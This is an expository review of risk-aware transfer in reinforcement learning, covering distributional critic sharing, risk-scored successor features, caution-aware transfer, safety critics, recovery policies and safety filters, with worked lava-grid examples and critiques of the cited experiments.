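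One way to pass a distribution of returns is distillation, which trains the learner's critic, the network that predicts returns, to copy the advisor's. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for a slow and a fast critic within one agent. The fast critic minimises the squared difference from the slow one, averaged over quantile levels. If both critics' outputs rise with the level, this average is the squared Wasserstein distance between their distributions, so predicting a return of −3 where the slow critic predicts −30 counts as a large error.

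In *Transfer Heterogeneous Knowledge Among Peer-to-Peer Teammates*, Xue, Luo and colleagues (2020) had agents copy histograms from each other while they were all still learning. Each agent explored on its own and added the situations it met to a shared memory. The agents then sent each other their histograms for a sample of those situations, trained to match them, and went back to learning from their own experience. The best ratio tested was nine training steps on an agent's own experience for every step of copying.

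In the Atari game Phoenix, two agents that shared histograms averaged 184 and 167 points, compared with 156 for an agent that learned alone. In a simulated battle between teams of two ships, the average score rose from 6.75 to 40.3. The agents chose actions by their mean returns, and Xue and colleagues measured scores, not accidents. Their measure of mismatch between histograms ignores how far apart two returns are, so confusing 10 with −30 counts as no larger a mismatch than confusing 10 with 9, if the probabilities are the same. The results are evidence that sharing distributions can speed up learning, but not that it makes agents safer.

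*Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) measured safety. Several agents trained in versions of a task that had the same states and actions but different dynamics and rewards. They did not share their policies or experience. After each round of training, a server averaged the parameters of their quantile critics and sent the result back to all of them.

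Averaging can obscure the worst returns in the distributions, an effect that Millard and colleagues call mean-smearing. For example, suppose ten agents store their quantiles in tables. For one agent, the risky action is the earlier lottery, and for the other nine it always returns 10. The averaged worst-tenth value is (9 × 10 − 30)/10 = 6, which is higher than the safe action's 5. Even a cautious agent using this average would therefore choose the risky action in the one environment where it is dangerous.

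To limit this, each agent stores recent versions of its own critic and combines them into a reference distribution that gives more weight to versions with worse tails. The agent then keeps its updated critic close to this reference. In two of the four methods that Millard and colleagues compared, the policy learned from CVaR as well as the mean.

The first task was a warehouse grid in which six clients each controlled three robots. A catastrophe could occur when a robot entered a hazardous cell. The second was highway driving with five clients, where an accident was defined as a collision. The results are averages over 30 runs.

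| Method | Warehouse return | Catastrophes | Highway return | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 483 | 3.2% | 23.2 | 81.1% |
| Shared critics | 555 | 2.4% | 27.8 | 73.6% |
| Shared critics and CVaR | 545 | 2.0% | 30.2 | 67.8% |
| Shared critics, CVaR and reference | 436 | 1.7% | 31.2 | 65.3% |

Sharing critics reduced harm in both tasks, even when the policies did not use CVaR. Adding CVaR reduced harm further. But Millard and colleagues did not test CVaR without sharing, so it is unclear how much of that further reduction depends on sharing.

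The reference distribution helped most clearly in the warehouse, but agents using it got lower returns than agents that shared nothing. Millard and colleagues explain that entering a hazardous cell rarely triggered a catastrophe, so dangerous policies often got higher returns. On the highway, the last reduction in the accident rate, from 67.8% to 65.3%, is small compared with the variation between runs and could be due to chance. Even the best method had an accident in about two out of three episodes.

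These agents trained at the same time and could correct each other's critics after every round. An advisor that has finished training on a source task gets no correction from the target task. The experiment therefore supports sharing distributions between similar tasks, but does not show what happens when a fixed distribution is used in a task with a new hazard.

### Chance and ignorance

A return distribution represents randomness in the environment but not the advisor's uncertainty about it. Suppose an advisor has tried the risky action ten times. There is a 35% chance that it has never seen the loss, in which case its distribution would put all the probability on a return of 10 and give the learner no sign that the action could be harmful.

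A common way to estimate ignorance is to train several advisors separately, as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. They are more likely to disagree where they have little experience. An engineer has to keep their distributions separate, because merging them can make ignorance look like chance. If nine advisors predict a certain return of 10 and one predicts a certain return of −30, merging their predictions gives the risky lottery, with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −30. Merging the predictions of ten advisors who all predict that lottery gives the same distribution. A few trials in a simulator would show who is right in the first case, but more trials would not remove the risk in the second, so the learner needs a risk measure to decide whether to gamble.

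Da Silva and colleagues suggested measuring an agent's confidence by the entropy of its return distribution, which is higher when probability is more spread out. Agents could then ask for advice in states where this entropy is high. This assumes that an untrained agent starts with a nearly even histogram, which narrows as it learns. An even histogram over C51's 51 values has an entropy of about 5.7 bits.

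But entropy reflects chance as well as ignorance. An advisor that has learned the risky action's return distribution exactly still has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and more training won't lower it. An advisor that has never encountered the loss can have an entropy of zero, which makes it look more confident even though it has learned less.

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) measure unfamiliarity separately and use it to set the agent's level of caution. Their agent trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error tends to be small in familiar states and larger in new ones, and the agent adjusts its risk level at every step, becoming more cautious when the error is larger. In simulated walking tasks, this reduced failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared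 with agents that had a fixed risk level or did not account for risk. A learner could do the same with an advisor's distributions, using a more cautious risk measure where the advisor had little experience. Schubert and colleagues did not test transfer between agents.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses an ensemble for reward but a single quantile critic for cost. This matters for safety because the cost estimates can reflect the chance of harm but, without an ensemble, do not show where the agent knows too little about harm.

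Ensembles can also miss a new hazard. If the hazard looks the same to the advisors' sensors as something harmless in the source task, all of them will make the same mistake, and comparing them gives the learner no warning.

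## Re-scoring old policies under a new reward, with risk counted

An advisor's return distribution and Q-values describe returns under one reward, so they are out of date if the target task rewards the same events differently. But the advisor's policy may still be useful. An engineer who has stored several old policies can calculate how well each would perform under the new reward without running any of them, and the learner can then choose among them in each state.

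### Old policies, new weights

The calculation requires a reward that is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing what happened on a move:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

The features φ mean the same thing in every task, and only the weights w change. The successor features ψ(s, a) are an old policy's expected discounted totals of these features, starting with action a in state s. An agent learns them in the same way as Q, with a feature in place of the reward. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so

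Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Scoring an old policy under new weights therefore takes one dot product per action.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and loses 10 for each breakage. From a certain state, old policy A delivers 10 parcels and breaks 0.2 on average, while old policy B delivers 7 and breaks none. A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 7. If the loss per breakage rises to 20, A drops to 6 and B becomes the better choice.

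### Choosing again in every state

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, who introduced successor features in 2017, combined them with a rule called generalised policy improvement. In each state, the learner scores every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxⱼ Qⱼ(s, a)

Qⱼ is the value of taking action a and then following old policy j in the target task. The learner can follow policy A in one part of a building and policy B in another.

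If the scores are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. Taking the top-scoring action once and then following the old policy used to compute that score is at least as good as following any old policy from the start, because each old policy's own next action was among the options. For the same reason, choosing again in each later state cannot make things worse.

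If scores can be wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 4. Barreto and colleagues also compared the combined policy with the best possible policy for the target task. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, build on that second result, which limits the shortfall to

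2 (φ_max × D + ε) / (1 − γ)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and D is the distance between the target's weights and those of the closest source task.

Both limits hold only if ε covers every state, action and old policy. Because the rule picks the highest score, it favours overestimates. If nine old policies correctly score a fatal move at −10 and a tenth wrongly scores it at 9, the learner takes the move unless another action scores above 9.

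### Adding variance to the score

The guarantee covers average returns, so the combined policy can still be reckless. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, score old policies by the entropic risk measure instead, which they approximate as

score = mean + (β/2) × variance

As before, β is negative for a cautious learner. Suppose the delivery robot's return has a variance of 60 under A and 4 under B. With β = −0.1, A scores 8 − 3 = 5 and B scores 7 − 0.2 = 6.8. The learner now chooses B, even though A has the higher mean.

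The variance also has to adjust to new weights. The method therefore stores a covariance matrix Σ for each state and action, which records how much each feature's total varies and how the totals vary together. The variance of the return is then wᵀΣw. For policy A, let the number of parcels have a variance of 10 and the number of breakages a variance of 0.4, with a covariance of −0.5 because episodes with breakages deliver fewer parcels. The variance of the return is

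10 + 10² × 0.4 + 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 60

If the loss per breakage rises to 20, the variance rises to 190 and A's score drops to −3.5.

The agent learns Σ from its own surprises. Let δ be the difference between what it expected and what it now expects after one move, φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). Then

Σ(s, a) = E[δδᵀ + γ²Σ(s′, a′)]

In the last slippery cell of the lava grid, moving right usually turns out 0.49 better than expected, but one time in a hundred it turns out 48.51 worse. The average of the squared differences, weighted by probability, gives a variance of about 23.8.

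The learner still needs to count risk when re-scoring old policies, even if they were trained to be cautious. Gimelfarb and colleagues show this on a 5-by-5 grid with two types of trap. Both types carried a penalty of 20 in one source task and no penalty in the other. In the target task, only the first type carried the penalty. Each old policy was optimal for a cautious agent in its own task. The learner missed the best cautious route when it scored these policies by mean return, but with risk counted (β = −0.1) it found that route by joining parts of the two old ones.

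### What the guarantee leaves out

Gimelfarb and colleagues prove two limits for the entropic measure. With N moves left in the episode, the combined policy falls short of the best old policy by at most 2Nε. This holds for any deterministic old policies, cautious or not. If the old policies are also optimal for the same β in their own tasks, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

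2N(δᵣ + ε)

where δᵣ is the largest reward gap between the target and its closest source task. Both tasks must have the same states, actions and dynamics.

The error ε includes everything that the mean and variance leave out, which can be a lot when accidents are rare. In the lava grid, the edge route has a mean return of 42.57 and a variance of about 66.4. With β = −0.1, its approximate score is 39.3, but its exact entropic value is 28.8. With an error of 10.5, the guarantee allows a loss of 126 over only six moves, so it is useless here. Both scores are still below the detour's certain 42, so the edge route is correctly ranked lower.

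The next table compares the approximate and exact values for four actions that end the episode, again with β = −0.1.

| Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Approximate score | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, or −30 one time in ten | 6 | 144 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| 18 or −6, equally likely | 6 | 144 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 5, or 45 one time in ten | 9 | 144 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

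The approximation gives a rare disaster the same score as an ordinary gamble with the same mean and variance. It also ranks the last action below a guaranteed return of 5, although that action never returns less than 5. The exact measure never ranks an action below a return that the action always meets or exceeds, and the proof relies on this property.

Gimelfarb and colleagues considered calculating the exact measure from return histograms, but the exponentials in the measure caused numerical problems. They also say that CVaR would be difficult to use because it depends on percentiles and has no similar expansion that could be stored and reused.

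### Tests in four rooms and on a robot arm

The first experiment used a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms, with 18 objects of three types. Every 20,000 moves, a new task began and each type of object got a new random value between −1 and 1. Some cells held traps, which had a 5% chance of going off at each step that the agent spent there. A trap that went off subtracted 2 and ended the episode, and Gimelfarb and colleagues counted this as a failure. They ran 128 tasks in a row and repeated the experiment 30 times, with β = −2. (Their pseudocode leaves out the half in the formula, so variance counts twice as much as this value suggests.)

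Failures per task gradually fell for the cautious learner and rose slightly for the same method without caution. The cautious learner also collected less reward because it skipped objects in the two rooms with traps. Changing β from 0 to −4 lowered its total reward by about 25%, compared with about 75% for a cautious version of an older policy-reuse method, which also failed slightly more often.

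The traps stayed in the same cells throughout, so the stored features already included the danger. The experiment shows that caution carries over to new goals in a familiar place, but not what happens when a new trap appears.

The second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints. The arm trained on 4 target positions and then had to reach 8 others. Danger zones surrounded 6 of the 12 positions, including 4 of the 8 untrained ones. At each step inside a zone, the arm had a 3.5% chance of a failure, which reduced the reward by 3 but did not end the episode. An arm that stayed at the edge of a zone gave up 0.24 per step in reward for closeness to the target, while failures inside the zone reduced the reward by only 0.105 per step on average. An agent that maximised its mean return would therefore enter the zones.

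| Method | Return on the 8 test targets | Failures on the test targets |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features with caution | Far higher than either method without successor features | Considerably fewer than without caution |
| Successor features without caution | Reached every target | Higher, because the arm ignored the danger zones |
| Caution without successor features | Could not reliably reach some targets | Slightly fewer than with successor features at most settings of β, and equal at β = −4 |

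These results are averages over 10 runs. The last row shows that the cautious arm failed a little less often without successor features than with them. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest this is because the arm with successor features solved more of the tasks, which required it to hover close to dangerous areas. An arm that never finds the target has fewer chances to fail there. Counting risk reduced failures, while successor features mainly helped the cautious arm solve more tasks.

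As in the four rooms, the goal was new but the hazard had been present during training. While reaching for other targets, the arm could enter a danger zone and learn about the danger from the failure.

### Modelling each feature separately

Learning a full covariance matrix worked poorly with neural networks. Each variance estimate depends on an estimate of the mean, so errors build up. For the arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues instead learned a histogram of returns for each of 13 features, one for closeness to each target and one for failures. They took the mean and variance from each histogram and set all covariances to zero.

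Adding the features' variances separately can understate risk when one accident causes two kinds of loss. Suppose the lava grid's target task adds 50 for reaching the goal and subtracts 50 for a fall. Every episode on the edge route ends in one or the other, so a fall also forfeits the goal reward. Ignoring the small penalty per move, the return has a variance of about 288. The separate variances of the two features add up to only 144, so a learner with β = −0.1 would subtract 7.2 for risk when it should subtract 14.4.

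In the arm task, the simplification may have made the learner more cautious instead. When the arm gets closer to a target inside a danger zone, it earns more reward for closeness but also fails more often. These effects partly offset each other in the return, so ignoring the offset overstates the variance. An engineer could check the direction of the error by running the old policies in a simulator and comparing the variance of their total returns with the sum of the separate variances.

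### Caution only in the new task

El Hajj Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, argue that engineers should train source policies without regard to risk. They may not know which dangers the target task will contain, and cautious policies may all avoid the same places, which leaves the learner fewer routes to choose from. Their method, Caution-Aware Transfer, adds caution only when it scores the old policies in the target task:

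score = Qⱼ(s, a) − cρⱼ

Here ρⱼ is a penalty for old policy j, and c sets the penalty's weight. The penalty depends on the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. It can penalise time spent in danger, variation in the reward per step, or behaviour unlike an expert's.

A penalty for time spent in a danger zone can catch harm that variance misses. If an old policy enters the zone in every episode and always gets the same return, the variance of its return is zero, but the penalty still counts against it. Successor features make the penalty easy to recalculate if they count visits to each cell, because the engineer can mark any cell as dangerous afterwards, but someone has to know where the new danger is.

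The main experiment penalised time in danger with

ρ = −log(0.5 − share of time in danger)

The penalty is 0.69 for a policy that never enters danger, 0.92 for one that spends 10% of its time there, and 2.30 for one that spends 40%. It becomes infinite only at 50%. This barrier permits far more exposure than most engineers would accept, unless c is large enough to make the smaller differences in penalty matter.

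Another problem is that ρⱼ is one number for the whole policy. Subtracting it from every action's value leaves the policy's ranking of actions unchanged, so with only one old policy the penalty has no effect. With several, the penalty can be too high or too low for the learner's current position. Suppose one policy crosses a danger zone early and is safe afterwards. A learner already past the zone still counts the penalty against that policy, and may take a slower route unnecessarily. Another policy may have no penalty because it never enters the zone from its usual start, but would cross the zone from a cell it does not normally visit. If the learner reaches that cell by following a different policy, the zero penalty does not reflect the danger.

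El Hajj Chehade and colleagues limit the shortfall from the best cautious policy to

2δᵣ / (1 − γ) + (4L + K)c

where K is the largest possible penalty and L limits how fast the penalty changes with the share of time spent in each state. More weight on caution therefore loosens the limit, which stays above zero even if the target is identical to a source task. The penalty for time in danger has no finite K or L near its barrier. The proof also assumes that the penalty barely changes from one state to the next along a route, which is least likely to be true at the edge of a hazard.

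### Should the source agent be cautious?

Evidence against training source policies to be cautious comes from a gridworld in which random slips could push the agent into danger. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues trained two cautious source policies that avoided a danger block, then added another danger block in the target task. The agent went in the wrong direction and failed about 80% of the time when they used Gimelfarb and colleagues' cautious transfer method. With transfer that ignored risk in the target task, it took a path close to the danger and failed about 15% of the time.

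The 80% failure rate appears to come mainly from not reaching the goal, while the 15% rate comes from slipping into danger. If wandering is harmless and danger is fatal, the agent that failed 80% of the time may be safer. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues also designed the test to expose the problem, so it shows that cautious transfer can fail badly but doesn't measure how often that happens.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cautious training either, because both methods appear to have reused the same cautious source policies, with only the scoring changed. A second experiment compared two scores on ten other target grids, using three source policies trained without regard to risk.

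| Source policies | Score in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Mean and variance of the return | Failed about 80% of the time |
| Apparently the same cautious policies | Mean only | Failed about 15% of the time |
| Trained without regard to risk | Mean and variance of the return | Not cautious in several of the ten grids |
| Trained without regard to risk | Mean and time in danger | Cautious in almost all of the ten grids |

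The last two rows are evidence that a direct penalty for time in danger can work better than one for variance when the danger changes. Neither team scored cautious source policies by time in danger too, in the same grids, which would be necessary to test the effect of source training itself.

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues also tested a simulated arm with four source policies, adding a danger region that was absent in training. Over 100 trials, the arm entered the region much less often with their method than with transfer without caution, and ended slightly further from the goal on average. This is closer to a new hazard than any experiment by Gimelfarb and colleagues. But the test had only one target and one danger region, and the method used the region's position. It also did not include Gimelfarb and colleagues' cautious method for comparison.

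In the lava grid, the learner can find a safe detour using a single advisor whose policy was trained without caution, to maximise mean return. In the cell above the start, moving right onto the edge route has a mean return of 43.57 and moving up has a mean return of 43. With β = −0.1, the risk of the edge route lowers its score to 40.3, so the learner moves up. From the top row, the advisor's own policy continues safely to the goal, although the advisor would never have taken this detour from the start. Caution-Aware Transfer would not find the detour here, because its penalty has no effect with only one old policy.

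Re-scoring alone can fail when the safe route takes several cautious moves in a row. Suppose the safe road starts two cells away, but the advisor turns back from the cell in between because the edge route has a slightly higher mean return. The score for the first step toward the safe road then includes the full risk of the edge route plus two wasted moves, so the learner never takes that step. A cautious old policy would continue from the cell in between to the safe road, and its score would show that the first step is worthwhile.

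It therefore seems better to keep both kinds of policy. The first guarantee by Gimelfarb and colleagues applies to any mixture of them, contrary to the claim by El Hajj Chehade and colleagues that the method requires cautious source policies. If the scores are accurate, adding a policy cannot lower the guaranteed level. In practice, each policy takes time to train and adds estimates that might be too high. Cautious source training is most useful when the hazards stay in place. Whether or not they move, the learner has to count risk again in the target task.

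### Changed dynamics

Both methods assume that actions have the same effects in the source and target tasks. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that trains in a dry corridor and then meets rain, but the assumption fails if the rain makes the floor slippery. In the lava grid, doubling the slip probability raises the variance of the edge route from about 66 to about 127. Stored successor features would still give the old variance, so the learner would underestimate the risk by almost half.

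Nikulski and colleagues extend successor features to changes in dynamics. They write the probability of each next state as a weighted sum of known patterns, with weights p, just as the reward is a weighted sum of features. For example, the patterns could be movement on dry ground and movement on ice. The score of an old policy becomes

Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

where τ is a stored matrix in place of the vector ψ. The learner can then change both sets of weights. But if the old policy's dynamics differ from the target's, the formula uses the new dynamics only for the first move. After that, it still describes the old world. A patch of ice directly ahead would affect the score correctly, but the effect of ice further along would be wrong.

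The error limit therefore includes a term

2γκR / (1 − γ)³

where R bounds the size of the reward and κ bounds the largest difference in next-state probabilities between the target and any stored task. All the stored tasks have to be close to the target, because any of them can supply the winning score. If a single percentage point of probability moves, κ is at least 0.02. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this term alone allows a loss of about 39,600, although no return can exceed 100.

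The experimental results were more encouraging than the limit. Nikulski and colleagues trained the agent on four combinations of slip probability and step penalty in a 3-by-4 grid with a good exit worth 1 and a bad exit worth −1. They then gave it the correct weights for 620 combinations. Averaged over five runs, it chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that trained on the same four tasks but did not represent changes in dynamics. They did not use a risk measure or count how often the agent took the bad exit, and its remaining errors could include the cell beside that exit.

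### When the new weights are unknown

Re-scoring also requires the target's weights. In many applications, the learner can discover them only by acting, for example when the reward comes from a user's reactions. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, estimate the weights from the rewards seen so far and choose the policy that maximises

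ψ · ŵ + √b × uncertainty

where ŵ is the current estimate and b sets how strongly the learner explores. The uncertainty is high for policies that lead to features the learner has rarely seen. If each feature marks one region of a map, a region with no visits can have ten times the uncertainty of a region with 99 visits.

Like the method of Lecarpentier and colleagues, this one draws the learner to unknown regions, whether they are rewarding or harmful, and its score has no separate term for harm. A cautious learner would need to subtract the uncertainty for features that might be harmful, or be given those features' weights in advance.

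The same problem affects the four-room experiment. In the pseudocode of Gimelfarb and colleagues, every weight starts close to zero in each new task, including the weight for failures, whose true value is −2. The learner's stored features include the trap's location, but at first the learner gives the trap almost no importance. The first failure moves the weight to about −1. Variance scales with the square of the weight, so the learner then counts only about a quarter of the trap's true variance, and 56% after a second failure. If the engineer set the failure weight to −2 at the start of every task, the learner could avoid the traps before setting one off.

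## Passing a danger estimate or a cautious teacher

Re-scoring treats failure as one feature of the reward, so the learner acts cautiously only once the penalty for failure is known. An engineer can instead pass on knowledge of danger separately from any reward. One option is to screen the learner's choices with an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to failure. Another is a cautious teacher, a policy that takes control when the learner gets into danger. Both can work for learners with new goals, but they depend on how the source environment responds to actions, so they can fail if the new environment responds differently.

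### Estimating the chance of failure

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the chance that an action leads to failure. It follows a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at its first failure, so with γ_safe = 1 the critic gives the probability of ever failing. In the last slippery cell of the lava grid, moving right has a value of 0.01. One cell earlier the value is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, and in the first slippery cell it is 0.0297. A γ_safe below 1 gives distant failures less weight. With γ_safe = 0.9, a failure certain to happen 30 moves ahead counts as 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042.

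In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) use a safety critic to protect an agent while it learns a new task. The critic, Q_safe(s, a), estimates the risk of taking action a in state s. The agent first trains on a source task where failures are acceptable. In the target task, a filter blocks every action with Q_safe(s, a) above a threshold ε, and the agent chooses among the rest. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

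The result depends on which policy the critic describes. The table shows two critics for the lava grid with γ_safe = 1. One is for an agent that follows the edge route from wherever it can, and the other is for an agent that keeps using a filter with ε = 0.005.

| Cell and move | Risk if the agent then takes the edge route | Risk if the filter stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Start, up | 0.0297 | 0 |
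| Start, right into the lava | 1 | 1 |
| Above the start, up | 0 | 0 |
| Above the start, right | 0.0297 | 0.01 |
| Above the start, down | 0.0297 | 0 |

The first critic rejects every move from the start. Going up leads to a safe cell, but the critic rejects that move too because its estimate includes the danger of the edge route that the advisor would take from there. The second critic allows the move up and blocks the turn onto the edge route one cell later, so the agent can still take the top row.

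Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the screened policy. They warn that data from early, random behaviour can make a careful action look dangerous, because reckless actions follow it. During source training, the agent also favours actions just below the threshold, so the critic learns where the boundary lies.

They tested the method in three simulated tasks and compared it with an agent with the same pre-training but no critic. A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and the agent without a critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate during learning was 1%. A robot hand had to turn a cube further than in the source task. With this method, it dropped the cube less often than with any other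 method tested, but the agent without a critic turned the cube better.

These rates cover only the target task, not failures during source training. The threshold also changed what the agent learned to do. In the navigation task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 walked around the pits, and one with a threshold of 0.2 crossed the bridge.

### When the estimate is too low

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries in the target task stays within the threshold, under four assumptions:

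- The critic is exact for every state and action in its experience.
- The source data cover every state and action that comes up in the target task.
- Every safe state offers a safe action.
- An action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above ε.

The experiments do not rely on these assumptions. The lava grid violates the last one if the threshold is 0.05, because slips have probability 0.01. More importantly for transfer, the critic is defined using the source task's dynamics, so a critic that was exact in the source task can be wrong in the target task.

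If the threshold is 0.05 and the slip probability rises from 1% to 10%, the filter still allows the edge route because its stored estimate remains 0.0297, but the real risk is now 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With the stricter threshold of 0.005, the filter would still block the edge route, and the learner would stay safe on the top row. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection when a known hazard gets worse.

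It helps much less when the hazard moves. In the altered grid, where the lava is one row higher, the critic still assigns zero risk to moves along the top row, which is now slippery. It assigns a risk of 1 to the first step along the bottom row, which is now the safe route. Even the strict filter therefore blocks the safe route and allows the slippery one.

Further learning can correct an underestimate of danger but not an overestimate. If the learner takes an underestimated action and falls into the lava, the critic learns from the failure. If the critic keeps its estimates in a table and moves them a tenth of the way towards each outcome, a single fall raises an estimate of 0.0297 to 0.127, and the filter blocks that action from then on. An overestimated action stays blocked, so the learner never collects the data that would correct the estimate. In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, the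 critic does not learn in the target task, so neither error is corrected.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Blocking dangerous actions helps only if a safe one remains. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy, the recovery policy, to find it. The task policy is trained to maximise reward without regard to risk. If the critic's risk estimate for its proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy, which is trained only to reduce the estimated risk, chooses the action instead.

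When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the training record pairs the result with the action the task policy proposed, rather than the action the robot took. For example, if the task policy proposes driving forward but the recovery policy brakes and the robot stops, the record pairs stopping with the proposal to drive forward. The task policy then learns that this proposal does not move the robot. Without this relabelling, the agents rarely completed their tasks.

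The critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of failure before the task policy takes its first step. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm lifts one block from among others, they added noise to the controls when the arm was near the block so that blocks were likely to topple.

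This early training mattered more than later updates. In the block task, performance fell much more without it than when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning during the task. The main experiments used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Because the recordings came from the same environment as the task, the results show that knowing about local dangers in advance helps, but not that this knowledge carries over to a different environment.

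Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by

(successes + 1) / (constraint violations + 1)

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it scored 3 times as high, with three runs per method. Agents that cause very different amounts of harm can get the same score. An agent with 199 successes and 19 violations scores 10, as does one with 19 successes and 1 violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues also report the two counts separately, and say their method had fewer violations at a similar success rate.

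In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough to escape. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a system could call a human supervisor at that point. That would work for a slow robot arm, but a supervisor would probably not react in time to stop a car from crashing.

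### Judging actions the critic has never seen

A critic needs training data on the actions it judges. An advisor trained only on cautious behaviour in the lava grid would have stayed on the top row and never tried a move from a slippery cell. If it stored its danger estimates in a table, the estimates for those moves would still have their starting values. With starting values of 0, the filter would let the learner step down into the lava, and with starting values of 1, it would block the whole middle row. A neural network could give those moves any estimate between 0 and 1.

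Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, describe this coverage problem in filters for robots that act on camera images. Their critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure, not how likely failure is:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

The margin ℓ(s) is positive in safe states and negative in failures, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. V is the smallest margin along the safest available path. If the margins on that path are 5, 3 and 4, V is 3.

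Earlier methods learned these values by letting a safety policy practise inside a learned model of the world and storing what it did. Nakamura and colleagues point out that such a policy may never grasp the object. When the filter later evaluates a robot that drags or lifts the object, it relies on estimates for actions that rarely appeared in the critic's training data.

Their solution is to take half of the training episodes from the safety policy and half from the policy that performs the task. They tested this on a real robot arm holding an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm lifted the bag diagonally and always spilled the sweets. With a filter trained on the mixed data, it slid the bag along the table instead. When the filter was trained without the mixed data, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. The published plot shows ten movements per method, so the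 difference may be as small as two spills.

Another experiment tested the filter on a learned policy that sometimes grasped the bag badly. The table gives averages over three starting positions with 20 trials each.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy when risk is high | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Picks the nearest safe action, abrupt margins | 0% | 62% | 38% |
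| Picks the nearest safe action, smooth margins | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the gain from 38% to 80% came from finishing the task more often. This gain appears to come from combining smoother margins with smaller corrections, not from the mixed data. If margins jump abruptly from safe to unsafe, most actions look equally good until just before a failure, and the filter cannot guide the robot to a better grasp in time.

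Mixing the data requires a task policy that already exists and stays the same while the critic trains. In transfer, the advisor usually trains before a policy for the target task exists, and the learner's policy then keeps changing. An engineer could approximate the mixture by training the advisor's critic on data from policies with many different goals, so that some resemble what the learner will try.

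More varied data does not have to bring back the excessive pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues warn about. In the recursion for the safety critic, the action a can come from any behaviour, as long as the next action a′ comes from the policy the critic is meant to describe. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic this way on recorded collisions. It learns to estimate the danger of taking the reckless action and then following the current policy, including its recovery mode.

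### A limited horizon and a pessimistic ensemble

Even broad source data will leave gaps, so it helps to know where the critic's estimates are unreliable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several critics and use the more pessimistic ones. Each critic predicts whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next H steps. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so the training program stores them separately and keeps replaying them.

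The method combines the critics' predictions using CVaR, applied here to critics instead of returns. Suppose five critics put the chance of staying upright at 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.54. The mean is 0.88, but the average of the lowest two is 0.745. If the robot needs a predicted chance of at least 0.8, the action would pass under the mean but fail under the more pessimistic average.

When an action fails the test, the filter changes it just enough to restore the required level of safety, but it corrects less when the critics disagree. The share of the needed correction that it makes is

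g² / (g² + σ²/λ)

where g measures how strongly predicted safety responds to the action, σ is the spread of the critics' predictions, and λ is the penalty for falling short. If σ²/λ equals g², the filter makes half of the correction. If σ then doubles, it makes only a fifth. Disagreement therefore makes the filter more likely to step in and also weakens what it does. The weaker correction avoids large changes based on poor estimates, but it could leave the robot with little protection in unfamiliar states. An engineer may prefer to stop the robot there if stopping is safe.

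Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground, with random errors in its actions or with sudden pushes. The robot completed more episodes with their method than with a standard controller trained with varied physics, either alone or with a filter that looks only one step ahead. The advantage was largest when disturbances were frequent.

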